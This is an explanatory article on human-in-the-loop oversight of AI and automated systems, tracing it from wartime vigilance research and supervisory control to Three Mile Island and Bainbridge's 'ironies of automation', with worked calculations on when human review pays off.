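# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI systems: its origins in supervisory control and its limits as a regulatory remedy

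## What a human in the loop is asked to do

Human-in-the-loop oversight means assigning a person to check an automated system's output and to correct or stop the system when it goes wrong. Doctors do this when they review diagnoses proposed by software, welfare officers when they review fraud alerts, and programmers when they approve the commands of an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions. The idea grew out of supervisory control, the engineering study of people who direct semi-autonomous machines, and several laws now require some version of it.

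A human in the loop appeals to lawmakers because a person who takes part in a particular decision is concrete and easy to identify, and so makes a convenient target for a rule. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price make this point in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), but they criticize policymakers for rarely spelling out what they want that person to accomplish. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, goes further and says that simply adding a person is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes.

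### In, on and out of the loop

A person is *in the loop* when the system's output cannot take effect until that person acts. The PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, guidance from Singapore's data-protection regulator, gives the example of a doctor who uses AI to identify possible diagnoses of an unfamiliar condition, then chooses one before anything is done to the patient. A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. For example, satellite navigation keeps to its route unless the driver changes it. People are *out of the loop* when the system acts and nobody can override it first. Examples include an online shop's product recommendations and the ride-hailing company Grab's matching of drivers to passengers, which makes over 5,000 allocations a minute, too many for a person to look at each.

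Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch, which settles some cases that the loop terms leave vague. Software that waits for approval has a gate, even if the person approving is inattentive. Software that allows thirty seconds for a veto and then proceeds has a switch, because its output takes effect even if the person is away. The labels apply to particular decisions, not whole machines. In Baum and Laux's example of an autonomous car, the driver must confirm each lane change (in the loop) and may overrule the choice of route (on the loop). The driver cannot intervene in emergency braking, which is over before a person could react, but can perhaps adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

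Some scholars define these roles differently. Crootof and colleagues count anyone involved in an individual decision as in the loop, even people with no real power to change it, because lawmakers tend to think of the role that way. Baum and Laux are stricter than most and reserve the word "oversight" for the on-the-loop role. They argue that someone whose click the process requires is a component of that process, and that a person who approves everything unread isn't overseeing anything. It is reasonable not to count a required click as oversight, but one person often works both in and on the loop. In common usage, including the EDPS's, an overseer is anyone who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene.

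Machine-learning researchers also use "human in the loop" for people who label data while a model is being trained. The model may repeatedly send them the examples on which it is least certain, and their labels go back into the model and change its later behaviour. An annotator who labels X-rays for training cannot stop a wrong diagnosis once the model is in use. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, stress that nobody designs such a loop to provide oversight. They advise anyone who encounters a claim of a "human in the loop" to find out whether the person is involved during training or during live decisions, and what evidence there is that the person has any effect.

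Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the meanings of "human in the loop" overlap in the case of AI agents. A user who approves an agent's action is there both to prevent harm, as in aviation, and to authorise a consequential act, as with autonomous weapons. The developer may also use the record of those approvals as training data.

### What the person is for

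Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person in the loop might fill, some of which, such as preserving jobs or slowing a system down, have no bearing on accuracy. Four purposes come up most in arguments for oversight. The first is to catch and correct errors before they do harm. The second is legitimacy, since a person can give reasons that help those affected accept or contest a decision. The third is dignity, on the view that letting a machine settle a serious matter in someone's life treats that person as an object. The fourth is accountability, which requires a person who answers for the outcome.

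When an official signs a refusal letter, the applicant has someone to argue with and someone to blame, even if the official missed a mistake in it. Human oversight can therefore serve legitimacy, dignity and accountability while failing as a safeguard, so a good argument that it protects dignity does not show that it improves safety.

Error-catching is the easiest purpose to measure. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a fraud-detection system called MIDAS, which accused people of fraud and, if they did not respond, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all with no person involved. An audit later found that 93% of those accusations were wrong. Crootof and colleagues report that when a person had reviewed the case, 44% of accusations were still wrong. Review seems to have helped a good deal, although nobody assigned cases to reviewers at random and the reviewed cases may have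 been different to begin with.

### Four steps to a catch

To stop a faulty output, an overseer has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it means, decide to intervene, and act in time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same sequence, using the example of a radiologist who checks an AI tool's reading of scans. The radiologist sees that the tool has missed a finding or reported one that is not there, judges that the mistake endangers the patient, decides to override it, and changes the report.

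Any of these can fail while the others work. Noticing fails when the relevant cue never reaches the overseer, arrives too late, or appears in a form nobody would pick out. Understanding fails when the overseer sees the cue but misreads it, perhaps because past experience suggests a harmless explanation. Decisions can fail even when perception is sound, and the EDPS notes that operators may not override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. Action fails when the overseer lacks time or authority. When the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

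Stanislav Petrov is a famous case of all four steps going right. In 1983 he was on duty with the Soviet Air Defence Forces when a warning system reported an imminent nuclear attack, and he judged the report to be a malfunction. Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, in the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), credit his grasp of the limits of machine analysis. They add that he had 30 minutes to decide, whereas present-day automated systems act in milliseconds. Petrov also had the advantage that the machine's mistake arrived as an alarm. Most overseers get no such signal to stop and think, because a faulty output looks much like the sound ones around it.

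Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a human overseer is effective only if they have all of causal power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

An overseer must complete all four steps to catch a fault, so small failure rates at each step compound. Suppose the overseer succeeds at each step 90% of the time, given success at the step before. The chance of catching a fault is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, so the overseer misses about a third of the faults. At 88% per step, the chance falls to 60%. Strengthening a step that already works does little to help. For example, training that perfects the overseer's understanding achieves nothing if the system leaves no time to act.

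### Hit rate, false override rate and the cost of review

The *hit rate* is the share of faulty outputs that the overseer catches. It means little alone, because an overseer who rejects every output catches every fault, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out. It should be read alongside the *false override rate*, the share of sound outputs that the overseer wrongly rejects or changes.

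This pairing comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability to distinguish two kinds of case from their readiness to say yes. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, one participant recognises 84% of the faces shown earlier but also claims to recognise 16% of new ones. Another recognises 98% of the earlier faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones. On the theory's simplest assumptions, both discriminate equally well, and the second participant just says yes on weaker evidence.

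*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who look for errors in AI output. The theory implies that telling overseers to be more suspicious will usually raise both the share of faulty outputs they catch and the share of sound outputs they wrongly override. Raising only the first requires making faulty outputs easier to tell from sound ones, through better information, more time or a more skilled overseer.

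Whether review is worth having then depends on what the mistakes cost. Let p be the fault rate (the share of outputs that are faulty), h the hit rate and f the false override rate. Let L be the loss that each catch averts, C the cost of a false override, and r the cost of reviewing one item. Review pays when

p·h·L > (1 − p)·f·C + r

The left side is the expected saving per item, since the organisation saves only when an output is faulty and the overseer catches it. The term (1 − p)·f on the right is the chance that the output is sound and the overseer rejects it. The organisation pays r for every item.

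Take 1,000 outputs of which 1% are faulty, and an overseer with a hit rate of 60% and a false override rate of 5%.

| | Overseer rejects | Overseer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Sound outputs | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

Leaving r aside, six catches have to outweigh about 50 false overrides, so review is worthwhile only if a missed fault does over eight times as much harm as a false override. A missed brain haemorrhage easily meets that condition when the false override is an unnecessary second look at a scan, but a typing error in an invoice may not. The overseer in this example correctly accepts 95% of the sound outputs, but nearly nine in ten of the rejections are mistakes. When r is included, each catch also has to justify about 167 reviews.

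This multiple is high mainly because faults are rare. With the same overseer and a fault rate of 10%, review is worthwhile once a missed fault does three-quarters as much harm as a false override; at 0.1%, it has to do 83 times as much. Item-by-item review therefore becomes harder to justify as the system improves, unless the remaining faults are very harmful. The false override rate matters as much as the hit rate. A perfect hit rate would lower the multiple in the example from about eight to five, while halving the false overrides instead would lower it to four. If the two participants in the face-memory example reviewed outputs with the error rates they had there, and 1% of the outputs were faulty, the one with the 98% hit rate would be a much worse choice of reviewer: a missed fault would have to do 50 times as much harm as a false override to justify the review, against 19 times for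 the other.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a closely related test, in which review is worthwhile only if the chance that an output is correct is below 1 − (the error rate that remains after review) − (the review cost ÷ the loss from an error). If a false override counts as an error with the same loss as any other, the two tests are identical. On the figures above, review then fails the test, because four missed faults and about 50 new mistakes raise the error rate from 1% to over 5%.

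One remedy is to have the overseer review fewer outputs. Suppose the 100 outputs with the lowest confidence scores contain eight of the ten faults. Reviewing only those, the same overseer catches about five faults and wrongly rejects about five sound outputs, so review is now worthwhile if a missed fault does roughly as much harm as a false override. This depends on the system giving its faulty outputs low confidence scores, and the EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot reliably assess the limits of their own capabilities.

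Rules about oversight usually base the human's role on the danger involved. The PDPC's framework, for instance, has organisations choose the degree of human involvement mainly from the probability and severity of harm, which correspond roughly to p and L. Under a note in the framework, they may also consider whether human involvement is feasible or meaningful. A high p and a large L make a good overseer more valuable without making the overseer any better at the job.

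An organisation can estimate p from an audit and put a price on L, C and r. The hit rate, h, is harder to handle because it is fixed in the inequality but may well change with the other variables. Someone who meets one fault in a thousand outputs might look less carefully than someone who meets one in ten. What determines h, and can a rule raise it?

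## From radar watch to supervisory control, 1948 to 1978

The first experiments on what determines an overseer's hit rate grew out of submarine hunting in the Second World War. British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for blips from German U-boats. They were well trained and had obvious reasons to try hard, yet the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, the Royal Air Force then asked for a study of the problem, which the psychologist Norman Mackworth carried out.

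### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth published the results in 1948. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes the apparatus as a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white face, one equal step every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, which the participant had to report. This happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or in 1% of the movements, the same fault rate as in the table of 1,000 outputs above. The task was hard only because of its length, which was up to two hours.

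Detections dropped by about 10 percent after the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement and have since found it in many other tasks. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, redraws curves from three laboratories. In the highest curve, detection falls from about 85 percent of signals to about 75 percent. In the other two, it falls from around 70 percent to slightly above 50 percent.

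Mackworth also tested some remedies. Participants who took a half-hour break after the first half hour recovered completely. Another group kept watch for two hours while waiting for instructions by telephone. The waiting made them worse overall, but their detections rose sharply after the only call, which came at one hour and urged them to try harder. Mackworth told a further group to be on high alert and expect more signals when a second display showed an aircraft entering a danger zone. This happened after an hour, and the warning made no difference. The telephone call may therefore have helped mainly by interrupting the watch, though the experiment cannot separate the effect of the ring from that of the message.

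Some evidence therefore supports limiting a watch to half an hour, but very little supports instructing the watcher to be alert. According to the 2025 review, telling participants how they were doing could also reduce or remove the decline. Mackworth could give such feedback because he knew when the pointer would skip. The overseer of a working system rarely gets it, because nobody else knows at the time which outputs are faulty.

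Rare faults are also harder to catch than common ones. In an experiment that Baddeley and Colquhoun published in 1969, participants saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. The share of such rows varied from 2% to 36%. Participants caught a larger proportion of them when they were common, but also raised more false alarms, so at least part of the gain came from being more willing to report one. In the terms of the review inequality, h and f both tend to fall as p falls. An organisation that measures its reviewers' hit rate in a trial with plenty of faults will probably overestimate the proportion they catch once faults are rare. Training can partly offset the drop in detection, since people who practise on frequent signals do better later, even when signals are scarce.

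Researchers still disagree about whether the watcher becomes worse at telling signals from non-signals or just less willing to report a signal. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that watchers grew more cautious, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they became worse at discriminating. *The vigilance decrement* raises a third possibility, that people stop attending for a while. Someone who looks away or daydreams reports neither real signals nor false ones, which is hard to distinguish statistically from a mixture of greater caution and poorer discrimination.

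Performance does not always decline during a watch. Adams and colleagues gave people complex displays, with between six and 36 places where a signal might appear, and found little or no decline over several hours, although detection was far from perfect throughout. A reviewer with varied and demanding material may therefore avoid the decline and still miss a lot.

### The 1951 list of what people and machines do better

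Mackworth's findings soon reached people who were deciding how much of air traffic control to automate. In 1951 ten psychologists, with Paul Fitts of Ohio State University as editor, reported to the US Air Navigation Development Board. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), included a list comparing people with the machines of the day.

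| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, with smooth and precise force |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
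| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Engineers still cite the Fitts list when they divide work between people and machines. Critics find it static and outdated, and object that it compares people with machines when designers should ask how the two will work together. De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend it in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They argue that it captures the most important regularity of automation, which is that designers automate a function when the machine does it better. Fitts's group had hedged the comparison because nobody could foresee what future machines might do.

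Watching over an automatic system fits awkwardly into the list because it involves both columns. An organisation wants a person there for judgment and improvisation (left-hand column), but to be ready when those are needed, the person has to sit through hours of repetitive checking (right-hand column).

Fitts and colleagues set out four possible arrangements for air traffic control: full automation, automatic control with a human monitor, semi-automatic control in which people perform the critical functions, and human control with better instruments. They had serious doubts about the second. Citing Mackworth's work, they called monitoring "one of the worst kinds of work situations" for keeping a person alert. They also argued that to take over in an emergency, a controller must understand the traffic picture at that moment and for a short time before it. Someone who has only been waiting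 for an alarm lacks that understanding, even if they are alert.

The group proposed reversing the roles. People would do active, interesting work that kept them aware of the traffic, and machines would check them and block dangerous mistakes, such as assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already worked in a similar way, with staff keeping the traffic moving and automatic equipment mainly responsible for preventing collisions. The psychologists also noticed that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose skill at manual control, which would make it even harder to take over.

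The group acknowledged that some of this was informed opinion. It noted that people did monitor electrical substations, and it asked for studies of power plants and military lookout posts to test its claim. In the foreword, Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, warned that readers might dispute the view that people are extremely poor monitors. Still, the 1951 report contains most of the arguments against using a person as a passive safeguard, decades before any law required one.

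### How much one person can watch

Mackworth's participants failed even though very little was happening. People can also fail when they have too much to watch, and in 1964 the psychologist John Senders estimated how much a person monitoring several dials can keep up with.

Senders borrowed a theorem from communication engineering. To follow a signal without losing information, an observer has to read it at least twice per cycle of its fastest fluctuation. That minimum is 2W times a second, where W, the signal's bandwidth, is the frequency of that fluctuation in cycles per second (hertz). Someone who looked at a swinging needle only once per swing might catch it at the same point every time and conclude that it was standing still.

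Suppose a person watches three dials with bandwidths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 Hz, and each look takes 0.4 seconds. The share of the person's time each dial takes is the number of looks it gets per second multiplied by the length of a look.

| Dial | Looks needed per second (2W) | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Hz | 0.2 | 8% |
| 0.2 Hz | 0.4 | 16% |
| 0.5 Hz | 1.0 | 40% |
| All three | 1.6 | 64% |
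| With a second 0.5 Hz dial | 2.6 | 104% |

Watching three dials leaves the person with about a third of their time to spare. The fourth dial pushes the time required past 100% of what is available, so the person must miss something, however hard they try. At 0.4 seconds a look, the limit is reached when the bandwidths add up to 1.25 Hz, since 2 × 1.25 × 0.4 = 1. To bring the load back under the limit, the designer has to remove some dials, slow them down, or make each one quicker to read.

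The rule is for someone who needs to follow the whole course of each signal, so it can overstate the burden for others. An overseer who only needs to know whether a temperature has passed a limit can look less often while the needle is far from it, and two dials that always move together need little more attention than one. But the calculation also overestimates how much an overseer can monitor, because in practice the overseer has to think about what the dials mean and has other work to do.

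### Remote hands and the problem of delay

Fitts's group had wanted to give people active work, and engineers working separately arrived at a form of it for different reasons. Around 1945 Raymond Goertz of Argonne National Laboratory developed mechanical arms for handling radioactive material. The operator moved a control arm on the safe side of a wall, and a linked arm on the other side copied the movement. As Thomas Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, electrical connections and closed-circuit television soon replaced the mechanical linkage, so the operator could be any distance away. Much of the later work took place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Sheridan was an engineer.

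An operator on Earth who moves a mechanical arm on the Moon sees the result about 2.6 seconds later, the time it takes for the command to go out and the picture to come back by the direct route. If the operator keeps moving the arm in the meantime, the picture is always out of date, and the arm overshoots before anyone can see that it has reached the object.

Some engineers had assumed that delay would make remote manipulation impossible. William Ferrell, who worked with Sheridan at MIT, showed in the mid-1960s that it does not. Ferrell's operators adopted what he called a "move and wait" strategy: they made a small movement without feedback, stopped until the picture caught up, and then made the next one. They did this so consistently that Ferrell could predict how long a job would take:

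time with delay ≈ time without delay + (number of waits × length of delay)

Ten waits of 2.6 seconds add 26 seconds to a job. A signal sent by relay satellite takes five or six seconds for the round trip, so ten waits add close to a minute. A radio signal to Mars takes about six minutes for the round trip even when the planet is at its closest, so ten waits would add about an hour.

Ferrell's manipulator could only move in two directions and grasp. Black (1970) tested Ferrell's result on an arm with six degrees of freedom in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, an MIT thesis that Sheridan supervised. Black produced the delay by running one videotape through two machines, so that the second played back the scene 3.5 seconds after the first recorded it. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from hole to hole and fitted a plate over a peg. Task time again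 grew in proportion to the number of waits. The delay did most harm in the parts of a task that required the greatest precision, and the final positioning of an object took up a larger share of the total time. The operator therefore loses most time on the last few millimetres, where a sensor at the far end could detect contact immediately.

### From operator to supervisor

In 1967 Ferrell and Sheridan proposed putting a computer at the far end and letting it close its own control loop. The computer reads its sensors, compares the readings with the goal, and corrects the arm without waiting for Earth. The person sends goals such as "grasp the block" and looks at the outcome. If the computer can complete a grasp on a single command, the person waits 2.6 seconds once instead of ten times. Sheridan adds that the arrangement has advantages even without a transmission delay, because a remote arm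 may have to react faster than a distant person can to avoid a collision or keep hold of an object.

McCandlish (1966) had already tested this division of labour in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, another thesis under Sheridan. Participants used a pair of simulated fingers on a computer screen to pick up a block and put it into a hole. They could steer the fingers themselves or call up any of three automatic routines, for picking up the block, searching for the hole, and lowering and releasing the block. While a routine ran, the computer ignored their steering, but they could switch the routine off at any time. To measure how much attention the task demanded, McCandlish counted the commands each participant sent. The routines had some advantages when the task was difficult to control directly. The evidence is modest, since the participants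 were three of McCandlish's friends and the routines were designed for this one task.

McCandlish described the change as a shift in the person's role from "operator" to "supervisor", who issues complex instructions and expects the machine to request more if it cannot carry them out. But the supervisor has to express what they want in terms the machine can execute, and McCandlish quoted an earlier author's paradox that the closer the machine's language comes to ordinary speech, the more work it takes to fit one's meaning to it.

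Sheridan and Verplank (1978) gave supervisory control its standard definition in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a technical report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. A device with sensors, motors and a computer can make decisions and control itself for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it from a distance and occasionally operates it directly or reprograms it. Because the definition limits both time and conditions, it does not cover a person who glances at a system that runs unaided for months in circumstances nobody anticipated.

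### Taking a nut off a bolt

An MIT system called SUPERMAN shows the arrangement at work. Its operator, as Brooks and Sheridan explain in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, dealt with the unpredictable parts of a task and left the well-defined subtasks to the machine. To remove a nut, the operator put together a short program by moving the arm and pressing labelled buttons:

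1. Place the gripper on the nut and record the position.
2. Grip with a set force and turn by 180 degrees.
3. Pull away from the bolt.
4. If the resistance is above a set limit, the nut is still attached: move back, let go, and start again from step 1.
5. If the resistance is below the limit, the nut is free: stop and return control to the operator.

The fourth step is the machine's own control loop. The arm may need many half-turns, and the operator does not have to approve or even watch them. Because the computer measured all positions relative to where the arm started, the same program worked on a nut at any angle. The operator could join it to a second program that put the nut in a box, and run both with one button.

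Sheridan later divided the supervisor's work into five functions, all of which appear in this example. The supervisor *plans* how to tell when a nut is free, *teaches* the computer by recording the positions and setting the force limit, *monitors* the arm as it turns, and *intervenes* if it slips. Afterwards they *learn* from the result, perhaps by choosing a lower limit for a rusty bolt. The other four functions help with monitoring, since a person who wrote the program knows what the arm should do next.

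To intervene, the operator pressed a stop button or pulled on the control stick. Even here, taking over caused trouble, because the operator's control arm had stayed where the operator left it while the computer moved the remote arm. The system needed a special transition state to realign the two arms before manual control could resume. SUPERMAN's designers could fix this mismatch in software. An operator's mistaken belief about what the machine has been doing is harder to correct, and such beliefs later caused many of the failures in aircraft and control rooms.

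Supervisory control was meant to extend human reach, not to have a person police the machine. Divers were dying in the North Sea oil fields, no robot of the 1970s could do a one-off job on the seabed on its own, and supervisory control let a person work there from the surface. The experiments reflect that purpose. Black measured completion times and waits, and McCandlish measured time, fuel and the number of commands. Neither reported how often a supervisor noticed the automatic part's mistakes, so their results support supervisory control as a way of getting work done but provide almost no evidence of how well it works as a safeguard.

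### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's report also contains a scale of the ways a person and a computer can share a decision. The version below puts the scale in plain words and adds the loop terms.

| Level | What the computer does | Person's place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, until the person has decided what to do and hands over the execution | In the loop |
| 2 | Helps to work out the options | In the loop |
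| 3 | Helps to work out the options and suggests one | In the loop |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | In the loop |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | On the loop |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always tells the person afterwards | Out of the loop |
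| 8 | Does the whole job and tells the person only if asked | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides what to tell the person | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, does it, and decides whether to tell the person | Out of the loop |

At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it. This is the change from Baum and Laux's gate to their switch. From level 7 onwards the person can no longer prevent the action, and the levels differ mainly in how much the person finds out. Later critics objected to combining these differences in a single scale. The scale is still useful for describing who does what, but it is not a ranking of safety, since a person at level 5 may approve everything without reading it.

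Level 6 also depends on there being "plenty of time". Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had questioned that assumption in 1960 in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He accepted that people can in principle criticise and correct what a machine does, but warned that a machine may act so fast that the correction arrives long after it could do any good. The remote computer that Ferrell and Sheridan proposed has this problem. It gets round the delay by acting before the supervisor can see what is happening, so it can also complete a wrong action before the supervisor can stop it.

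Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt in time should first be sure that the purpose they have given it is the one they really want. SUPERMAN's operators could check this easily. They ran a new program, watched what the arm did, fixed any mistakes, and saved the program once it worked.

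## Why human monitors missed failures, 1979 to 2010

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, opened correctly to release excess pressure but then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for over two hours. A light in the control room led the operators to think the valve was shut, but the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that a signal to close had been sent to the valve.

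The plant's automatic protection started high-pressure pumps, which fed in water at 1,000 gallons a minute. But the operators saw a high water level in the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure, and feared that the whole system was filling up. They cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. With a valve stuck open at the top of that tank, its level could rise even while the reactor was losing water. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods. The Commission concluded that if the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

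The operators therefore missed the open valve and overrode the pumps, which had responded correctly. The override turned a minor incident into a severe accident. A mistaken override can do more harm than the fault that prompted it, but people who argue for a human in the loop usually focus on the machine's mistakes.

The operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong but misunderstood what it was, and inattention was not the cause. Over 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, several instruments ran off their scales, and the printer that logged the alarms fell far behind events and then jammed. The indicator light for the relief valve was itself originally a safety measure. The President's Commission notes that the plant added it after the valve stuck open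 in an incident a year earlier.

Other investigators named "operator error" as the fundamental cause of the Three Mile Island accident. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on, but thought that this did not explain why they had turned it down. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor by the same manufacturer, and the operators there had also interfered with the pumps because the pressurizer level was rising. No serious harm followed, because the reactor was at only 9 percent power and the crew closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer and the US nuclear regulator both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do in that situation. Two crews had made the same mistake for the same reason, which suggests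 that the fault lay more in their training and instruments than in the individuals.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave a more general explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. People learn these skills by running the process themselves, and automation has taken that practice away.

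Manual skill is one thing operators lose when they only monitor a plant, because it fades without use. Experienced operators change a plant's output with few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. Beginners overshoot, and the output swings around the target. An expert who has only been monitoring may therefore control the plant like a beginner after taking over. The swings also make diagnosis harder, because the operator cannot easily tell a faulty plant from a clumsy correction. Operators usually have to take over after something has already gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual.

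Operators also lose track of what the plant is doing. Those who controlled a process by hand would often come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its current state. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time for this. Fitts's group had said much the same about air traffic controllers in 1951. Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators would lack the manual experience from which the people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had learned.

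Bainbridge cites Mackworth for the claim that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. This overstates Mackworth's results, in which detection declined but did not collapse. Bainbridge has a better argument that the monitor's job is "an impossible task", and it applies even to a monitor who stays alert. A computer can decide faster than a person, using more variables and more precise criteria, so a person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the organisation brought in the computer because human judgment was not good enough, human judgment is a poor standard to check it against.

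Bainbridge's objection is strongest when the person has the same information as the machine, less time, and no independent sign of whether the decision was right. It is weaker when a result is much easier to check than to produce. The operator of SUPERMAN, for example, could see whether the nut had come off the bolt without following each turn of the gripper. The objection is also weaker when the monitor has information that the computer lacks.

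### What Bainbridge proposed

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly a process can go wrong and how easily it can be stopped. If shutting down is simple and inexpensive, the system should do it automatically. If operators have several minutes to work out what is happening, they can respond manually. With somewhat less time, they may be able to gain a few minutes through responses they have learned to perform without thinking, which requires frequent practice on a realistic simulator. When a failure takes only seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge says that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

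To help operators notice rare faults, Bainbridge recommends alarms and, if necessary, alarms that warn when other alarms fail. Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so the system should also monitor for unusual changes and should "fail obviously". Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also opposes adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system.

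Operators can keep up their skills by controlling the plant manually for a short period in each shift, or by using a simulator if that is impractical. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training should cover general ways of solving problems as well as particular responses. Bainbridge finds it ironic that organisations train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions do not cover.

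Several of these remedies restrict how the computer works or cost money. If a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even if other methods would work better. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice. An organisation that automated to save on labour has little incentive to pay for that training.

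*Ironies of Automation* draws on studies by others and on cases from industry, including a plant where the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present. It does not measure how much each problem contributes to missed failures. Later experiments studied some of these problems separately.

### Complacency

Automation complacency means checking a machine less because it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured it in two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulator, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. In the main task, participants kept a target centred and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. When the routine missed a malfunction, the participant was supposed to catch it.

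*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier account of the experiment, describes a version with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every 10 minutes, and each lasted up to 10 seconds. For half the participants, the routine's reliability was constant, and it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions for some and nine for others. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every 10 minutes. All 24 participants knew that the routine was imperfect.

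Participants with the alternating routine were soon catching over 80% of the malfunctions it missed. Those with the constant routine caught far fewer, and in the 1993 experiments the gap became substantial after about 20 minutes. When the routine failed completely for the last 20 minutes, the constant-routine group improved but did not catch up.

Among people with a constant routine, it made no significant difference whether the routine missed two or seven malfunctions in 10 minutes. The researchers concluded that its consistency had caused the complacency, perhaps because people form an early opinion of a machine and do not revise it while its behaviour stays the same. But each constant level had only about six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of reliability. If the explanation is right, a stable error rate, which engineers would normally welcome, makes a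 system harder to oversee.

Complacency also depended on participants having other work. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught the routine's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Mackworth's watchers also had only one task, but they still got worse. This may be because the pointer's skip was over in a second, while a faulty gauge stayed wrong for up to ten seconds.

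The experimenters told both groups to focus on the manual tasks, but the group with the alternating routine caught more failures without doing measurably worse on those tasks. The instructions therefore probably don't justify the constant group's weaker monitoring.

### Taking over after a failure

An overseer can know that a machine has failed and still struggle to take over. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this problem in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, using a navigation task in which an expert system (a program that applies rules to reach a decision) made some of the decisions. When the expert system failed, people who understood the situation poorly took longer to decide for themselves.

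They attributed this mainly to a shift from active to passive processing. Choosing a route requires people to compare the alternatives and think about what comes next. People who watch a program choose can see the same information without doing that work, so they understand the situation less well when the program stops. Those who kept more control lost much less understanding. This supports leaving the overseer some real decisions, rather than just asking for more attention.

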